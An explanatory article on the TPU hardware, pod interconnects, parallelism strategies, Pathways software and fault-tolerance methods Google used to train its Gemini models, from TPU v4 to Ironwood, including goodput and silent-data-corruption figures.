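# How Google trained its Gemini models on TPU pods, from TPU v4 to Ironwood

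## TPU pods and the Pathways software

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, which work with text, images, audio and video. Google trains them on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designed for machine learning. The first TPU, which the company announced in May 2016, could only run models that had already been trained. TPU v2 followed in 2017 and could also train them. Google installs its training chips in pods, which are groups of hundreds or thousands of TPUs with dedicated links between them. The largest Gemini training runs have each used several pods. The Pathways software lets one program direct all the chips in such a run.

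### What a training step does

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips take a batch of text, split into word fragments (tokens), and multiply it through the matrices layer by layer to produce predictions. In the backward pass, the chips start from the errors in those predictions and work back through the layers to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. An update rule called the optimizer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins with a new batch.

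This work is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, though many sources write FLOPs or FLOPS for either. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so it adds four FLOP, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token.

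Meta's LLaMA 3-70B, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training text, therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, one TPU v5p at its full rated speed would need 435 years for that. A pod of 8,960 of them would need about 44 days if each chip achieved 40% of its peak. (That share is the utilization.)

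Memory is the other reason for using many chips. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* puts the total for a parameter and its averages at 10 bytes. A TPU v5p has 96 GB of memory, so it can hold a model of roughly 9 billion parameters, with no room left for the intermediate results of the forward pass. Training LLaMA 3-70B on one chip would take 435 years, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory.

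### Inside a TPU

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and a TPU is built around matrix units designed for it. Each matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of small cells that measures 128 by 128 in TPU v4 and v5p and 256 by 256 in Trillium and Ironwood. The chip first loads one block of a matrix into the grid, one number per cell, then streams the input data across. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own number, adds the sum from the cell above and sends the result to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the edge without intermediate results being stored in memory. A 128 × 128 grid performs 32,768 FLOP per clock cycle. TPU v4 has eight such grids, so its rated 275 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) corresponds to a clock of about 1.05 GHz.

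A vector unit handles operations other than matrix multiplication. The parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory in the same package as the processor, and pass through a much smaller on-chip memory on their way to the grid. The grid sits idle if the parameters arrive too slowly.

The last component is the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), the set of links to other TPUs. Each TPU v5p has six links, and each carries 100 GB/s in each direction, while the chip reads its own memory at 2,765 GB/s. Traffic to another pod must use the data-center network, for which Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists 50 gigabits per second per chip, or 6.25 GB/s. The six links together therefore carry about a hundred times as much as a chip's share of the data-center network.

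| Chip | Year | Peak BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | Peak FP8 (teraFLOP/s) | Memory per chip (GB) | Pod size (chips) | Topology | Pod peak, BF16 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | none listed | 32 | 4,096 | 3D torus | 1.1 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 | none listed | 16 | 256 | 2D torus | 0.05 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | 96 | 8,960 | 3D torus | 4.1 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 918 | 918 | 32 | 256 | 2D torus | 0.23 |
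| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 9,216 | 3D torus | 21.3 |

BF16 is a 16-bit number format that Google introduced with TPU v2. It uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, because range matters more than precision in neural networks. FP8 uses half as many bits as BF16. It runs at the same speed as BF16 on v5p and Trillium, and at twice the speed on Ironwood. The rows for TPU v4, v5p and Ironwood come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The rows for v5e and Trillium (v6e) come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and *TPU v6e*, except for Trillium's FP8 figure, which comes from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

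The last column is multiplication. For TPU v4, 4,096 chips × 275 teraFLOP/s gives about 1.1 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP). An Ironwood pod has 19 times that peak, mostly because each chip is 8.4 times as fast, the rest because the pod has 2.25 times as many chips. Pod memory works the same way: 9,216 × 192 GB is about 1.77 petabytes. (Anyone who checks this against the table in the 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues will find a row that reads 1,769 petabytes. The unit is a slip for terabytes, and their text has the right figure.)

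These figures are upper limits. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) report in *TPU v4* that training a large language model on that chip averaged about 60% of peak performance. The textbook example above assumes 40%.

### Building a pod

Each chip in a 2D torus links directly to four neighbors, as on a grid, and the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge. A 3D torus adds a third direction, so each chip has six links. The wraparound halves the longest distance between two chips and doubles the capacity for the data exchanges that training depends on. A torus is also easy to extend, because the number of links per chip doesn't grow with the pod. But data for a distant chip must pass through all the chips in between.

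TPU v5e and Trillium pods go no larger than a 16 × 16 torus. The larger pods use a design that Google first used for TPU v4. They are built from racks of 64 chips, wired with copper as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each rack also holds 16 ordinary computers, called hosts, each controlling four TPUs. Google's engineers also considered an 8 × 8 × 8 cube, but its 512 chips would not fit in one rack.

Each cube has 96 optical links, 16 on each of its six faces. They run to optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. To close the loops of a torus, two links at the same position on opposite faces must reach the same switch, so each cube connects to 48 switches, with two fibers to each. A switch has 128 working ports, plus 8 for testing and repairs, so it can connect 64 cubes. With 64 chips per cube, the pod has 4,096 chips.

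The mirrors determine which cubes are neighbors. If all 48 switches connect a cube's outgoing links back to its own opposite face, that cube is a small torus by itself. For a job that needs 512 chips as an 8 × 8 × 8 torus, the control software arranges eight cubes 2 × 2 × 2, and every switch makes eight connections, one per cube. The connected chips assigned to a job are called a slice. A slice's dimensions only have to be multiples of four, so a user can also request 4 × 4 × 12.

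Google did this because a training job stops if any of its chips stops, and in the fixed wiring of TPU v3 a job could only use chips that sat next to each other. If each host works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 1,024 particular hosts are all up at once is about 0.003%. At 99.9%, it is 36%. With hosts at 99%, all 16 hosts in a cube are up 85% of the time, so on average about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable, and the switches can join any of them. There are therefore almost always enough cubes for a job on 48 (3,072 chips), but a job on all 64 still needs all 1,024 hosts to be up at once, however the switches connect them.

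*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when hardware fails in a TPU v4 pod. A monitoring program on each host detects the fault and alerts Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. Borg warns the job, which saves its state if it still can. The scheduler then chooses a healthy cube to replace the faulty one, the switches connect it, and the job restarts from its last saved state while the broken machine is sent for repair. On an average day 0.08% of host machines fail, or nearly one a day in a pod with 1,024 hosts.

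Switch failures are rarer but affect more of the pod, because every cube loses the links that ran through the broken switch. Most jobs keep running by routing data around the missing links. Zu and colleagues found that one language model ran 2.6% slower in that condition.

Scheduling also became easier. To place a 256-chip job on TPU v3, the scheduler had to find 256 idle chips in one contiguous block, and it sometimes moved smaller jobs to create one. On TPU v4, it can use any four idle cubes. This flexibility helps because job sizes vary widely. Jouppi and colleagues report that on a sample day in November 2022, 29% of slices were smaller than a cube and 8% had 2,048 chips or more. Installation was faster too. A TPU v3 pod could not be used until all 1,024 chips and every cable had passed their tests, so one late part delayed the whole pod. A TPU v4 rack could start running jobs as soon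 as its own 64 chips and their cables were ready. The whole optical system accounts for less than 5% of a pod's capital cost and less than 3% of its power.

Although the mirrors in the switches move in milliseconds, rearranging cubes into a new torus takes around 10 seconds, according to *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models. The report does not break down that time, but moving the mirrors is only one stage of setting up a slice. The control software also has to work out the connections and send commands to all 48 switches, and the links must come up at both ends.

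TPU v5p and Ironwood pods use the same cubes but have more of them, 140 and 144 respectively. A single job cannot always use a whole pod, though. Google Cloud customers can use at most 6,144 of the 8,960 chips in a v5p pod for a single slice.

### Dividing a model over the chips

With data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The chips then add up the gradients from all the copies and apply the same update to each. This requires exchanging a lot of data, but only once per step, and much of the exchange can run while the chips are still calculating.

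Whether it slows training down depends on the batch. The backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token. With *P* parameters, a batch of *B* tokens, *X* chips and a speed of *C* FLOP/s per chip, it takes 4*PB*/(*XC*) seconds. A gradient occupies two bytes and has to travel about twice, once to form the sum and once to distribute it, so over links that carry *W* bytes per second the exchange takes 4*P*/*W* seconds. The calculation takes longer, and hides the exchange, when

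*B*/*X* > *C*/*W*.

The result does not depend on the size of the model. How To Scale Your Model gives it for TPU v5p as 2,550 tokens per chip if the exchange uses one direction of the torus and 850 if it uses all three. At 850 tokens per chip, a full pod's batch is 7.6 million tokens. There is a limit to how large a batch is useful, because beyond some size extra text adds little to the quality of each step.

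Plain data parallelism can't train a model too big for one chip. A common variant splits the parameters and the optimizer's averages across the chips, and each chip gathers each layer's matrices just before using them and discards them afterwards.

Tensor parallelism, a form of model parallelism, splits every matrix across chips, and each chip computes part of every product. The chips must exchange intermediate results within each layer before the next multiplication can begin, so they need very fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a consecutive run of layers. This requires little traffic because data move only from one stage to the next, but the later stages are idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones at the end. Splitting the batch into many small pieces shortens the idle time.

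Engineers combine these methods and fit them to the torus. In an example from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, a 4 × 16 × 16 slice uses 4-way model parallelism along its short side and 256-way data parallelism over the other two. A pipeline may run better on a long, thin slice such as 4 × 4 × 32 than on an 8 × 8 × 8 one with the same 512 chips. Jouppi and colleagues found gains of 1.2 to 2.3 times from tuning the slice's shape and the model's settings together. Each chip has about a hundredth as much bandwidth between pods as within one, so the natural choice between pods is data parallelism, with a complete copy of the model in every pod. The Gemini Team did this for Gemini 1.0.

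Training of this kind is usually synchronous, so no copy starts its next step until all of them have combined their gradients. This keeps the mathematics simple, but one broken chip holds up thousands of working ones. Google tracks the effect of such delays with goodput, which the Gemini Team defines as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the elapsed time of the job. Goodput is separate from utilization, which measures how much of the chips' capacity is used while they are running. The 44-day run in the textbook example would take 49 days at a goodput of 90%.

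In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong number without raising an error, so training continues. Jouppi and colleagues attribute such defects to flaws that factory tests missed and to aging silicon. Data parallelism makes the problem worse because a wrong gradient on one chip enters the sum that every copy of the model uses.

### Pathways

Before Pathways, Google's researchers typically started an identical copy of their program on every host in a slice. JAX, the Python library in which Google writes its models, worked this way. Each host passed instructions to its own TPUs over a short, fast connection inside the machine. But the copies could exchange data only over the inter-chip links, so a JAX program could not run on more than one pod. This setup also made it awkward to give different chips different work, as a pipeline requires.

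*Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a single controller. The researcher runs one program, which requests virtual devices. A resource manager assigns physical chips to those devices and can later change the assignment. The system moves data over the inter-chip links within a pod and over the data-center network between pods. Existing JAX code runs without changes.

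A single controller sends its instructions over the data-center network, which is typically about ten times slower than the connection inside a host. If chips waited for a new instruction after every computation, they would be idle much of the time. Pathways avoids this with asynchronous dispatch. Suppose a computation on host B needs the result of a computation on host A. Host A queues its computation and immediately receives a placeholder for the result. It forwards the placeholder to host B, which reserves memory for the input and prepares its own computation while host A's is still running. The result then goes directly from chip to chip into the reserved memory, and host B's computation starts.

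When computations are very short, even this preparation takes too long if the hosts do it one after another. Pathways can have them all prepare at the same time, because a compiled function's input and output sizes are normally known before it runs. When a size depends on the data, Pathways has the hosts prepare in sequence instead.

Pathways also schedules chips as a group. A TPU runs one computation at a time and cannot interrupt it. If one chip starts program P and waits for data from a second chip, which has started program Q and is waiting for data from the first, both wait forever. A central scheduler for each group of linked chips prevents this by putting all computations in the same order on every chip in the group.

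Barham and colleagues first measured the overhead of the single controller. With trivial computations sent one by one, Pathways was clearly slower than ordinary JAX. The gap closed once each computation lasted at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs, or 35 milliseconds on 2,048. Extending that trend to the 8,960 chips of a v5p pod gives something like 150 milliseconds, though this is a guess from two points on differently configured machines. A training step for a large model lasts much longer. For LLaMA 3-70B, with a batch of about 4 million tokens, each step would take roughly a second on such a pod at 40% utilization. Barham and colleagues also tested real language models of up to 11 billion parameters on up to 512 TPU cores, and Pathways and JAX had identical throughput.

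The tests across the data-center network matter more for Gemini. A pipelined model with 3 billion parameters processed 131,400 tokens per second on one group of 128 cores, and the same number on four groups of 32 cores connected only by the data-center network. Barham and colleagues then trained models of 64 billion and 136 billion parameters with data parallelism over two groups. Each group summed its gradients over its own fast links and sent only the sums across the network, a transfer of 1,030 GB for the larger model. Throughput was about 97% of that of a single group with the same total number of chips. The larger test used two groups of 1,024 cores. Less than two years later, Google used the same software to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra on whole pods of 4,096 chips in several data centers, with one Python process coordinating the run.

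## Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5: training across several data centers

Google has described two Gemini training runs in some detail: those for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5, which followed in 2025. Both ran synchronously on several pods in several data centers. Google has not disclosed how many pods either run used.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Gemini 1.0 Ultra trained on TPU v4. A week after the launch in December 2023, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that the run covered "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He said Google did this because space and power limit how many machines fit in one place, and because a power failure at one site leaves the others running. A synchronous run that loses a site still has to stop, but it can restart from the complete copies of the model at the other sites.

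The first generation also had two smaller sizes, Pro and Nano. The Gemini Team says it trained the family on TPU v5e and TPU v4, and Ultra on v4, so at least part of the training for Pro or Nano must have used v5e. The team does not specify which model. DCD guesses that Google did not yet have enough v5e chips for Ultra. Pro needed only a fraction of Ultra's resources, and its main training phase took a matter of weeks.

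Ultra used model parallelism within each pod and data parallelism between pods. Google held back a few cubes in each pod for maintenance and as hot standbys, which are working machines that can immediately replace broken ones. The compiler scheduled data exchanges in advance to overlap with calculation as much as possible. The Gemini Team reports very little variation in step time, which matters because the other pods have to wait for the slowest one.

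The usual protection against failures is a checkpoint. The job periodically writes all its parameters and optimizer averages to storage, and after a failure every chip loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. On average, a failure sets the job back by half the interval between checkpoints, plus the loading time. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but increases the time spent writing checkpoints.

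For Ultra, Google recovered from failures by using the copies that data parallelism already creates. After each synchronous step, every pod holds the same parameters and averages. If a machine fails, its replacement can get the missing part from the memory of an intact copy, so the run loses little more than the interrupted step and the time to restart. Stored checkpoints are still useful if every copy is lost or if researchers want to return to an earlier point. Google Cloud now offers customers a system that combines both kinds of protection, saving the state in each machine's memory, in a second slice and in ordinary cloud storage. The company reports that this raised goodput by 6.59% on a TPU v5p job with about 35,000 chips.

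The Gemini Team credits the in-memory copies with raising goodput on its largest job from 85% to 97%, which cuts the lost time from 3.6 hours to 43 minutes per day. The team compares its recovery times with those of PaLM and PaLM 2, Google's earlier language models, but doesn't make clear whether the 85% comes from training one of those models or from an earlier stage of the Gemini work.

Silent data corruption was a harder problem because it doesn't trigger any recovery. The Gemini Team expected it to affect training every week or two. The team's main defense was to make training deterministic, so that the same program and data always produced exactly the same bits. Engineers could then repeat a suspicious calculation and treat any difference as a sign of faulty hardware. Google also tested idle machines to find bad chips before a job used them.

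Making computation deterministic slows it down on other hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had to turn off an optimized attention routine and force slower, repeatable algorithms. Meta used deterministic computation to test individual servers, not to run the main job. Numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of all interruptions, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs.

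### What has to travel between pods

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters shows why Google splits the work this way. Google has not published the size of Ultra or Gemini 2.5. The hypothetical model's gradients take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. The pod first sums them over its fast internal links, leaving each chip with the total for a different part of the model. In a TPU v5p pod with 8,960 chips, each chip then has about 22 MB to send to other pods. This takes 3.6 milliseconds at 50 gigabits per second, a chip's share of the data-center network.

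This is the time to send the data once in one direction. A common method is to send the data around a ring of pods twice, first to form the sum and then to distribute it. With *n* pods, each chip sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times its 22 MB, so the exchange takes 3.6 ms for two pods, 5.4 ms for four and never more than 7.2 ms. If each pod processes a million tokens per step at 40% utilization, the calculation takes about 365 ms. The exchange takes at most 2% as long, and most of the exchange can run during the backward pass.

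According to How To Scale Your Model, data parallelism between v5p pods is efficient as long as each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step, which is only 8 tokens per chip. The textbook's minimum for data parallelism inside a pod is 850 tokens per chip. The minimum is lower between pods, even though the network there is much slower, because all the chips in a pod share the work of sending a single set of gradients.

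Model parallelism between pods would require chips to exchange far more data. Tensor parallelism moves about eight bytes per token, per layer and per unit of the model's width (the number of values that represent a token between layers). A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has roughly 100 billion parameters. For a million tokens, its chips would exchange 6.4 TB of intermediate results, 32 times the size of the gradients, and would have to wait for that data in every layer.

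Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of the parameters. The amount of computation per token depends on the parameters that token uses, but the gradient traffic depends on all of the model's parameters. If the model had a trillion parameters and used 100 billion per token, the exchange would take ten times as long and the minimum batch would rise to about 710,000 tokens per pod, which is still feasible for a large run.

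The chips in a v5p pod could together send 448 terabits per second, but pods at different sites have to share long-distance fiber, and Google does not disclose the capacity between its sites. In the example, a link between two sites would need to carry only about 6.6 terabits per second in each direction to send 200 GB during a backward pass of about a quarter of a second. Several pods at one site could combine their gradients first, so that the site sends only one set. Each 1,000 km of fiber adds a delay of about 5 ms, which is small compared with a step of several hundred milliseconds.

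In a later experiment, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model without that capacity, across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Conventional synchronous training was more than 20 times slower than a new method that exchanges much less data. This isn't surprising, since sending 24 GB of gradients at 5 gigabits per second would take 38 seconds. The researchers hadn't tried to reserve extra bandwidth, which they would do for a large run. Google must have had far more capacity between sites for Ultra and Gemini 2.5.

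### Gemini 2.5

According to *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), the Gemini 2.5 models were the first model family trained on TPU v5p. The run used multiple 8,960-chip pods in several data centers, again with synchronous data parallelism. Hardware failures interrupted the run multiple times per hour.

That is more often than earlier failure rates would suggest. At the daily rate that Zu and colleagues found for TPU v4 hosts, about two of the 2,240 hosts in a v5p pod would fail each day. Salpekar and colleagues had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about five a day for the same number of hosts. At that higher rate, it would still take nine or ten pods to produce two interruptions an hour. The v5p machines may have failed more often, or the Gemini figure may include faults in chips, links and switches that the other counts leave out. Either way, the number of pods can't be reliably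 estimated from the number of interruptions.

Quick recovery from memory isn't enough if the job then has to wait for a replacement machine, which took 10 minutes or more. At two interruptions an hour, those waits would have taken up at least a third of the run. The main change since Gemini 1.5, the Gemini Team's baseline, was to continue training without waiting for a replacement. When a machine fails, the system drops the slice that contains it and rearranges the job over the remaining slices, which takes tens of seconds. The run then continues at about 97% of its normal throughput until the failed slice returns.

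If throughput falls in proportion to the missing chips, the 97% figure means that one slice held about 3% of the run's chips. A whole pod would be that small a share only if the run used about 33 pods, so Google probably divided each pod into several slices that could drop out separately.

Google's customers can choose between the two approaches. Google's *What happens when one machine dies in the middle of a multi-node training run?* calls them "pause and resume" and "replica resize". With replica resize, the surviving slices load the last usable checkpoint and continue training, and the job returns to full size when the replacement is ready.

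Fewer slices can mean a smaller batch, which might harm the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tested this on a 5-billion-parameter model by shrinking the batch as if slices were constantly failing in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. The model's average score on text benchmarks was 69.7, against 70.1 without failures. On image benchmarks it scored slightly higher with the simulated failures than without them (59.4 against 58.7), so differences of this size are probably noise.

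The second change concerned silent corruption. On earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find the faulty machine. The job was down for part of that time and then had to repeat every step that might be corrupt. For Gemini 2.5, the system monitored each step's metrics and immediately repeated any suspicious step. It then compared checksums (short numerical fingerprints of the intermediate results) from every chip. A mismatch identified the faulty chip, usually within a few minutes, and the system removed it from the job.

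The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, or one in 400, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. This means the system found real corruption in about 0.015% of all steps, or one in 6,700. The false alarms took little extra compute because the system repeated so few steps.

At least one step in 6,700 was corrupt. The true rate could be higher because the system repeats a step only if its metrics look odd, so it misses corruption too slight to affect them noticeably. A chip that makes exactly the same mistake twice could also pass the comparison, which is one reason to keep separate hardware tests. Even the minimum rate looks much higher than Ultra's one event every week or two. If a step took 10 seconds (Google has not published the real figure), Gemini 2.5 would have had a corrupt step more than once a day. The difference could be due to more chips, better detection, or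 single bad chips that each corrupted several steps before the system removed them.

Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood moves some of this checking into the chip. Its vector unit repeats a random sample of operations when it would otherwise be idle, and these checks have found defective chips that every other test missed.

The Gemini Team writes that both changes were relatively simple to make because of Pathways. Its single controller can choose which slices to use next, so thousands of hosts don't have to coordinate a new arrangement after each failure. The controller can also run small Python functions on all the hosts at once, which is how it collects metrics, finds slow machines and traces corrupt results to a particular chip.

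### Comparing 97% with 93.4%

For Gemini 2.5, the Gemini Team reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. About half of the remaining 6.6% went to rearranging slices, and the other half to rare cases in which that process failed. Rearranging slices therefore took about two minutes per hour, enough for four interruptions of 30 seconds each, which is consistent with the team's other figures.

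Ultra's 97% is the share of time spent on useful new steps, while Gemini 2.5's 93.4% is the share spent on all computing, including repeated steps. About 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays, which the team ran after going back to an earlier point to fix a problem with the model. If all steps take equally long, useful new steps took up 0.934 × 0.955, or about 89% of the time, compared with Ultra's 97%.

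Even 89% may be slightly too high, because the Decoupled DiLoCo Team also lowers goodput for steps that run with fewer slices than planned. If one slice had been missing throughout the run, at 97% throughput, goodput would be about 87%. With several failures an hour, a slice may well have been missing much of the time.

Jouppi and colleagues nevertheless write that Gemini 2.5 had a goodput of 93%, and they call Ultra's 97% "a similar measure at a smaller scale". The 93% is a reasonable measure of how well the pods kept running, since the paper is about hardware and a researcher's decision to go back and change the model isn't a hardware failure. But it is not comparable with Ultra's 97%. Their broader statement that TPUs can train giant models across regions at more than 90% goodput holds for Gemini 2.5 only if repeated steps count as progress.

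*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to avoid this confusion by multiplying three shares: the share of time a job has all the chips it needs, the share of that time in which it makes progress, and the speed of its calculations as a share of the best possible speed. The published Gemini figures cover at most the first two. If Gemini 2.5 achieved 40% utilization while computing, a goodput of 89% would mean that about 36% of the chips' peak capacity went into useful training.

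Gemini 2.5 had an estimated ten times as many interruptions as Ultra, or more, but lost only roughly twice as much time, so the fall from 97% to 89% does not mean that Google's methods got worse. Ultra lost about 43 minutes a day in total, so if each interruption took 10 minutes, it had at most about four a day. Gemini 2.5 had at least 48 a day, going by "multiple times per hour", and spent about 95 minutes a day not computing. The estimate for Ultra is rough, since the 10 minutes comes from the 2025 report, but even a considerable error would still leave Gemini 2.5 with many more interruptions.

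Even when a run can drop slices, every failure still stops the whole run for tens of seconds. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated much larger clusters, assuming that each chip causes one interruption a year, or about one an hour for a v5p pod. The team's alternative divides the chips into independent groups that each train their own copy of the model. The groups regularly exchange parts of their copies without waiting for one another, so a failure stops only one group.

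| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waits for repairs | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, drops failed slices | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |

Douillard's announcement compares the 88% for 1.2 million chips with 27%, the result for a system that waits for repairs. Google had already stopped using such a system by Gemini 2.5, so 58% is the fairer comparison. The failure rate is also arbitrary, so the table is better evidence of how scale affects each method than of what a real cluster would achieve. The team's largest training test of the new method used the 12-billion-parameter model.

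## Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3: the role of Trillium and Ironwood

Google has published much less about the hardware used to train Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3 than about that used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.5. The company announced that it trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, but two of its later papers raise some doubt about how much of the training ran on those chips. For Gemini 3, Google DeepMind confirmed only that it used TPUs. The evidence that these included Ironwood is indirect, based on timing and general statements about Gemini.

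### Trillium and Gemini 2.0

Google vice president Mark Lohmeyer wrote, "We used Trillium TPUs to train the new Gemini 2.0," in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU* (December 11, 2024). He did not say how many chips Google used, how long the run took, or whether all of the training ran on Trillium.

According to the announcement, Google had deployed more than 100,000 Trillium chips in a single fabric of Jupiter, its data-center network. Lohmeyer does not claim that Gemini 2.0 used all of them. He also writes that one training job could grow to hundreds of thousands of chips, but he is describing the system's capability, not a run that took place.

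A Trillium pod has only 256 chips, so 100,000 chips make about 390 pods. Google's multislice software runs one job across many pods, using the inter-chip links inside each pod and Jupiter between pods. The simplest way to divide the work is to put a full copy of the model in every pod, as Google did for Ultra. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, each Trillium chip would then have about 780 MB of gradients to send to other pods, compared with 22 MB per chip in a v5p pod, because the gradients are split among far fewer chips.

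That exchange can still finish during the calculation if each pod processes enough tokens per step. The minimum number of tokens per pod is a chip's speed divided by its network bandwidth. Suppose each Trillium chip can send 100 gigabits per second, which the fabric's stated capacity of 13 petabits per second between its two halves would allow. The minimum is then about 73,000 tokens per pod, almost the same as for v5p. But a v5p pod has more than 17 times the peak speed of a Trillium pod, so a job needs far fewer of them. A job on 100,000 Trillium chips would need at least 29 million tokens in every step, while v5p pods with the same total peak speed would need about 1.6 million. A batch of 4 million tokens would be enough for only about 54 Trillium pods, or 14,000 chips.

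Memory is another limit. A Trillium pod has about 8.2 TB, enough for at most 820 billion parameters at 10 bytes each, with no room left for intermediate results. Google could ease both limits with pipeline parallelism between pods, which Barham and colleagues had tested, but small pods still make a very large run harder to arrange.

They seem to work well at a few thousand chips. Google measured scaling efficiency, the actual speedup as a share of the ideal one, by training a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Efficiency was 99% on 12 pods and 94% on 24, measured against a four-pod baseline, so 24 pods did 5.6 times the work of four instead of six times. Against a single-pod baseline, efficiency stayed above 90%. A test with Llama-2-70B reached 99% on 36 pods, or 9,216 chips, which is less than a tenth of the 100,000-chip fabric.

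Google also found that 12 Trillium pods scaled better than a v5p cluster with the same total peak performance. The comparison used weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the number of chips so that each chip keeps the same amount of work. This is an easier test than scaling with a fixed batch size, and it can't continue indefinitely because batches are only useful up to a certain size.

### Can the later papers be reconciled?

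The *Gemini 2.5* report says that "this model family" was the first trained on TPU v5p. The same report introduces a "Gemini 2.X model family" that includes Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. If "this model family" refers to that larger family, Google also trained Gemini 2.0, or at least part of it, on v5p.

The team more likely meant only the 2.5 models. The passage gives failure statistics for a single run, and the training data end in June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 and in January 2025 for Gemini 2.5, so one pre-training run can't have produced both. Elsewhere the team writes of "the Gemini 2.5 family". However, it lists its advances since Gemini 1.5, not since 2.0, as if 2.0 belonged to the new generation.

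Google may also have used both chips for Gemini 2.0, as it had already used two kinds of TPU for the first Gemini family. It trained the smaller 1.5 and 2.5 models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predictions. If it did the same for 2.0, it could have trained the larger model on v5p and Flash on Trillium. Or it could have pre-trained a model on v5p and used Trillium for reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Much of that work is inference (running a model rather than adjusting it). These are guesses, but either would make both statements true.

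Jouppi and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left Trillium out of their 2026 history of Google's training supercomputers because it "is focussed on inference". This doesn't rule out training on Trillium, which Lohmeyer advertised as having more than four times the training performance of the previous generation. Google's labels are also not very consistent. Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, describes Ironwood as "purpose-built for the age of inference", yet Jouppi and colleagues count it among the training supercomputers.

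Lohmeyer's statement is direct and dates from Gemini 2.0's launch, so Trillium almost certainly did at least some of the training. Concluding that Trillium trained every size of Gemini 2.0 from start to finish would require a further assumption.

### Which TPUs trained Gemini 3?

There is no equivalent announcement for Gemini 3. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google trained the model on TPUs with JAX and Pathways. The card describes the advantages of TPU pods in general terms but does not give the TPU generation, chip count, number of sites or training duration. It also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so the model must have had its own pre-training run.

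The dates narrow down a little which chips Google used to train Gemini 3 Pro. The model has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5, and came out in November 2025, so at least the later part of its training must have taken place between those dates. Google already had v5p and Trillium by then. It unveiled Ironwood in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers in November, but may have used it internally sooner, as it trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium before that chip went on general sale. Google could therefore have trained Gemini 3 Pro on Ironwood, the older chips or both.

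Marini's article, published the same month Gemini 3 was released, comes closest to establishing which TPUs Google used to train it. The article describes Google DeepMind working with chip designers on features for "a model like Gemini" and states that Google's models "are trained on the newest TPU generations". "Generations" could include Trillium and v5p as well as Ironwood, and the article does not mention Gemini 3.

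Six months later, Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, called Ironwood the chip "behind advanced models like Gemini and Nano Banana". This could mean that Ironwood trained the models or that it runs them for users, and they again gave no version number. Jouppi and colleagues had an obvious opportunity to name a Gemini model trained on Ironwood, but their two Gemini examples are 1.0 on TPU v4 and 2.5 on v5p.

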